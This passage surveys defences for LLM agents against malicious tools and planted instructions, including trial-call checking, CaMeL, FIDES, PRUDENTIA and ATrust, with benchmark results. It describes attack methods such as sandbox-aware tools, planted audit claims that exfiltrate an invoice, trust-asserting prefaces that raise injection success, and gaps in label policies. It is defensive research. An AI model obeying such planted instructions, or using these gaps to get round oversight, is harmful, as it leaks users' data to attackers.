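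A few trials are unlikely to meet such a condition. If one call in a thousand triggered the harm and the host chose its trials at random, it would have a 0.3% chance of seeing the harm in three trials and would need about 700 for an even chance. Three trials without harm would therefore give the host little more reason to believe the tool is safe.

The team built 1,970 test episodes from existing agent benchmarks. In each one, the agent makes three trial calls: an ordinary request, a check that the returned data is consistent, and a further consistency test in a sandbox. A defence then accepts or rejects the proposed final call. Each harmful case has a matching safe one with the same task and tool interface, but with the missing safeguard restored.

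The paper's own defence, VISTA-Guard, counts the warnings, mismatches and changed identifiers in the trials. A fine-tuned language model uses these counts, along with details of the final call such as whether it switches off a safety feature, to estimate the probability that the call is dangerous. The system rejects the call if that probability is above a threshold set on training data.

| Defence | Harmful calls accepted | Harmless calls rejected |
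|---|---|---|
| ToolShield, GuardAgent or an untrained model as judge | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, with the full record | 22.2% | 80.4% |
| Word-frequency classifier, trained on VISTA-Guard's input | 9.1% | 17.7% |
| VISTA-Guard with Mistral 7B | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| VISTA-Guard with Llama 3.1 8B, shown only the final call | 4.5% | 89.0% |

Part of VISTA-Guard's advantage comes from training on this benchmark. Even a simple word-frequency classifier with the same training beat GPT-5.4. ToolShield and GuardAgent were designed for other kinds of attack. On unfamiliar kinds of tools, VISTA-Guard accepted only 2.4% of harmful calls but rejected 25.5% of harmless ones.

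The benchmark's harmful tools also leave clues. In the sample that Yan and colleagues discuss in detail, two of the three trial calls returned inconsistent data. A careful attacker could build a tool whose trial results contained no clues. VISTA-Guard would then have to rely on the final call alone, and the last row of the table suggests that it would reject most harmless calls.

More trials helped in a separate test with GPT-5.4 as judge. It blocked nothing after one or two trials. After three, it blocked 56% of harmful calls and 29% of harmless ones, and six gave the best overall result. A host could also rehearse the exact call in a sandbox with invented data before making it. This would expose a trigger that depends only on the inputs, but a tool that could detect the sandbox might cause harm only in the real call.

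### Labels that follow the data

No test can rule out every hidden danger, so a host also needs to limit what an unchecked claim can do. Information-flow control labels each piece of data when it arrives and copies the label to anything made from that data. Ordinary software then uses the labels to decide whether a tool call may go ahead, so the model doesn't have to recognise a lie.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and co-authors introduced in 2025, splits the agent into two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes how it works. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A second model, which cannot call tools, reads untrusted text and extracts values from it. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these tags and allows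 or denies the call.

Suppose the employee asks the agent to pay the invoice in a supplier's latest email. The planning model writes a program that fetches the email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment. If the email also claims the agent must run an audit tool first, the program doesn't change, because the planning model never reads the email. The account number keeps a tag showing that it came from the email. If company policy allows payments only to account numbers from its own records, the interpreter blocks the payment.

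The protection depends on what the policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which an agent takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The address correctly keeps its untrusted label, but the policy checks only the subject and body of the outgoing message, so it allows the call.

FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), gives the planner more freedom. It uses two kinds of label. One marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything made from a mix of the two is untrusted. The other lists who may read the data. If finance and the supplier may read one document, and finance and payroll may read another, only finance may read a summary of both.

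FIDES stores untrusted results in named variables. The planner can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents, so it can send a summary of emails without reading any of them. It can also query a separate model about the contents and restrict the answer to yes or no. In one example, the planner receives only a yes or no on whether an email requests a meeting, then creates a calendar event from details it never sees. If the planner reads a variable in full, its whole context becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks sensitive calls from then on.

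A yes-or-no answer can carry very little planted text, so a policy may allow the planner to act on one. But a false yes could be enough in the audit case. If the agent asks whether a web page requires an audit and runs the audit tool when the answer is yes, a false claim on the page can make it run the tool. The list of permitted readers could still protect the invoice if the policy enforces it for this call.

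A more basic gap is that both systems assume tool descriptions are trusted, so the audit publisher's sentence reaches the planner with a trusted label. One policy that Kolluri and colleagues use allows a call to send data out if either its context is trusted or the recipients may read the data. The audit call would satisfy the first condition, so the invoice would reach the publisher. Requiring both conditions would block the call if the publisher was not a permitted reader. The host could instead label every outside description as untrusted, but the planner reads descriptions before its first step, so every sensitive call would then need approval.

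The host also needs a source for its labels. Metere points out that MCP has no field for the sensitivity of the data a server may handle. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes requiring servers to state what each tool can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is verified. In an open market, hosts would need certification or some other reason to believe these statements. Even a correct label on the current call may not be enough. Aun and colleagues note that labels in CaMeL and FIDES are sound only if a tool's reply depends on the current call alone, but a tool can store a document from one call and include it in a later reply.

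### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never when the policies were on. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
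| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

In many of the failed banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES intentionally blocks the resulting transaction because the file is untrusted. CaMeL has a stricter form of the same problem. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation, since a planner that never sees the file can't know which steps the file contains.

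Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair to labels, because many real agents already ask a person before every consequential action. They measured the share of tasks that agents using the model o3-mini finished without any approval. An agent without labels, which had to ask before each such action, finished 24.3%, FIDES finished 50.1%, and their own system, PRUDENTIA, finished 59.1%. PRUDENTIA shows the planner the policies in advance, so the planner can avoid reading untrusted text unless it has to.

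PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to endorse a document, which changes the document's label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of ten separate calls. The user has to read the whole email carefully, though, because the approval would also cover any planted job.

### Widening trust one step at a time

In *ATrust*, Zhang and Lu (2026) try to avoid this loss by letting the trusted material grow during the task. At first it contains only the user's request. After each tool call, a small model that they trained for this splits the result into pieces and marks each as related or unrelated to the task, given what the system already trusts. The system condenses the related pieces, adds them to the trusted material and gives the planner the enlarged set.

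Suppose a user asks an agent to book a restaurant table using login details from a file. A defence that trusts only the request would stop the agent from using those details. ATrust admits them because the booking needs them, then admits the parts of the restaurant's page that explain how to book. It leaves out an unrelated instruction planted on the same page.

The researchers tested this on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 longer tasks in which outside sources often contain instructions the agent needs. The table gives the results with GPT-4o.

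| Benchmark and defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, none | 70.9% | 61.3% | 46.7% |
| AgentDojo, CaMeL | 33.9% | 33.1% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, ATrust | 79.1% | 66.8% | 1.2% |
| AgentDyn, none | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| AgentDyn, CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDyn, ATrust | 63.3% | 61.1% | 4.4% |

Without an attack, CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with any of the five models tested. These results come from the developers of a competing defence, but they fit CaMeL's design, which doesn't let outside text change the plan.

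Giving ATrust more trusted material to compare results with also made it safer. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time under the full system and 14.0% of the time when the small model compared each result only with the original request. Replacing the small model with larger ones that had no special training raised the rate to between 24% and 35%.

Zhang and Lu then prefaced each planted instruction with a sentence saying that the information sources were trusted and useful. The system is supposed to judge only relevance, but this unsupported claim raised the attack success rate from 3.6% to 12.1%. That was still well below the 50.2% for an agent with no defence.

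Relevance is also a poor test for the audit claim. A false statement that payments need an audit is as relevant to paying an invoice as a true one, so ATrust would probably let both through. Tool-Guard's checks have the same weakness.

### A true claim that nobody has checked

Suppose the agent is handling a payment to a new supplier and reads on an internal web page that such payments need an audit. The page is right, but nobody has confirmed it and the payments software doesn't enforce the rule.

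| Approach | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Sandbox test | The payment works without an audit, so the host finds no dependency |
| CaMeL | The plan doesn't change, so the agent pays without an audit unless the user had asked for one |
| FIDES | The planner can read the page, but the policy then blocks the payment or refers it to a person |
| PRUDENTIA | The planner can ask the employee to endorse the page, then run the audit and pay |
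| ATrust | The system admits the rule as relevant, and the agent runs the audit |

ATrust gives the right result without interrupting the employee, but it would probably act on a false page in the same way. CaMeL keeps a false page from affecting the invoice, but it also ignores a true one. With FIDES or PRUDENTIA, the employee has to answer a question, which is worthwhile at the stakes used earlier if the interruption counts as a loss of less than 0.9 units. If the host records the confirmed rule with its source and the suppliers it covers, the agent can apply it to the next new supplier without asking again.
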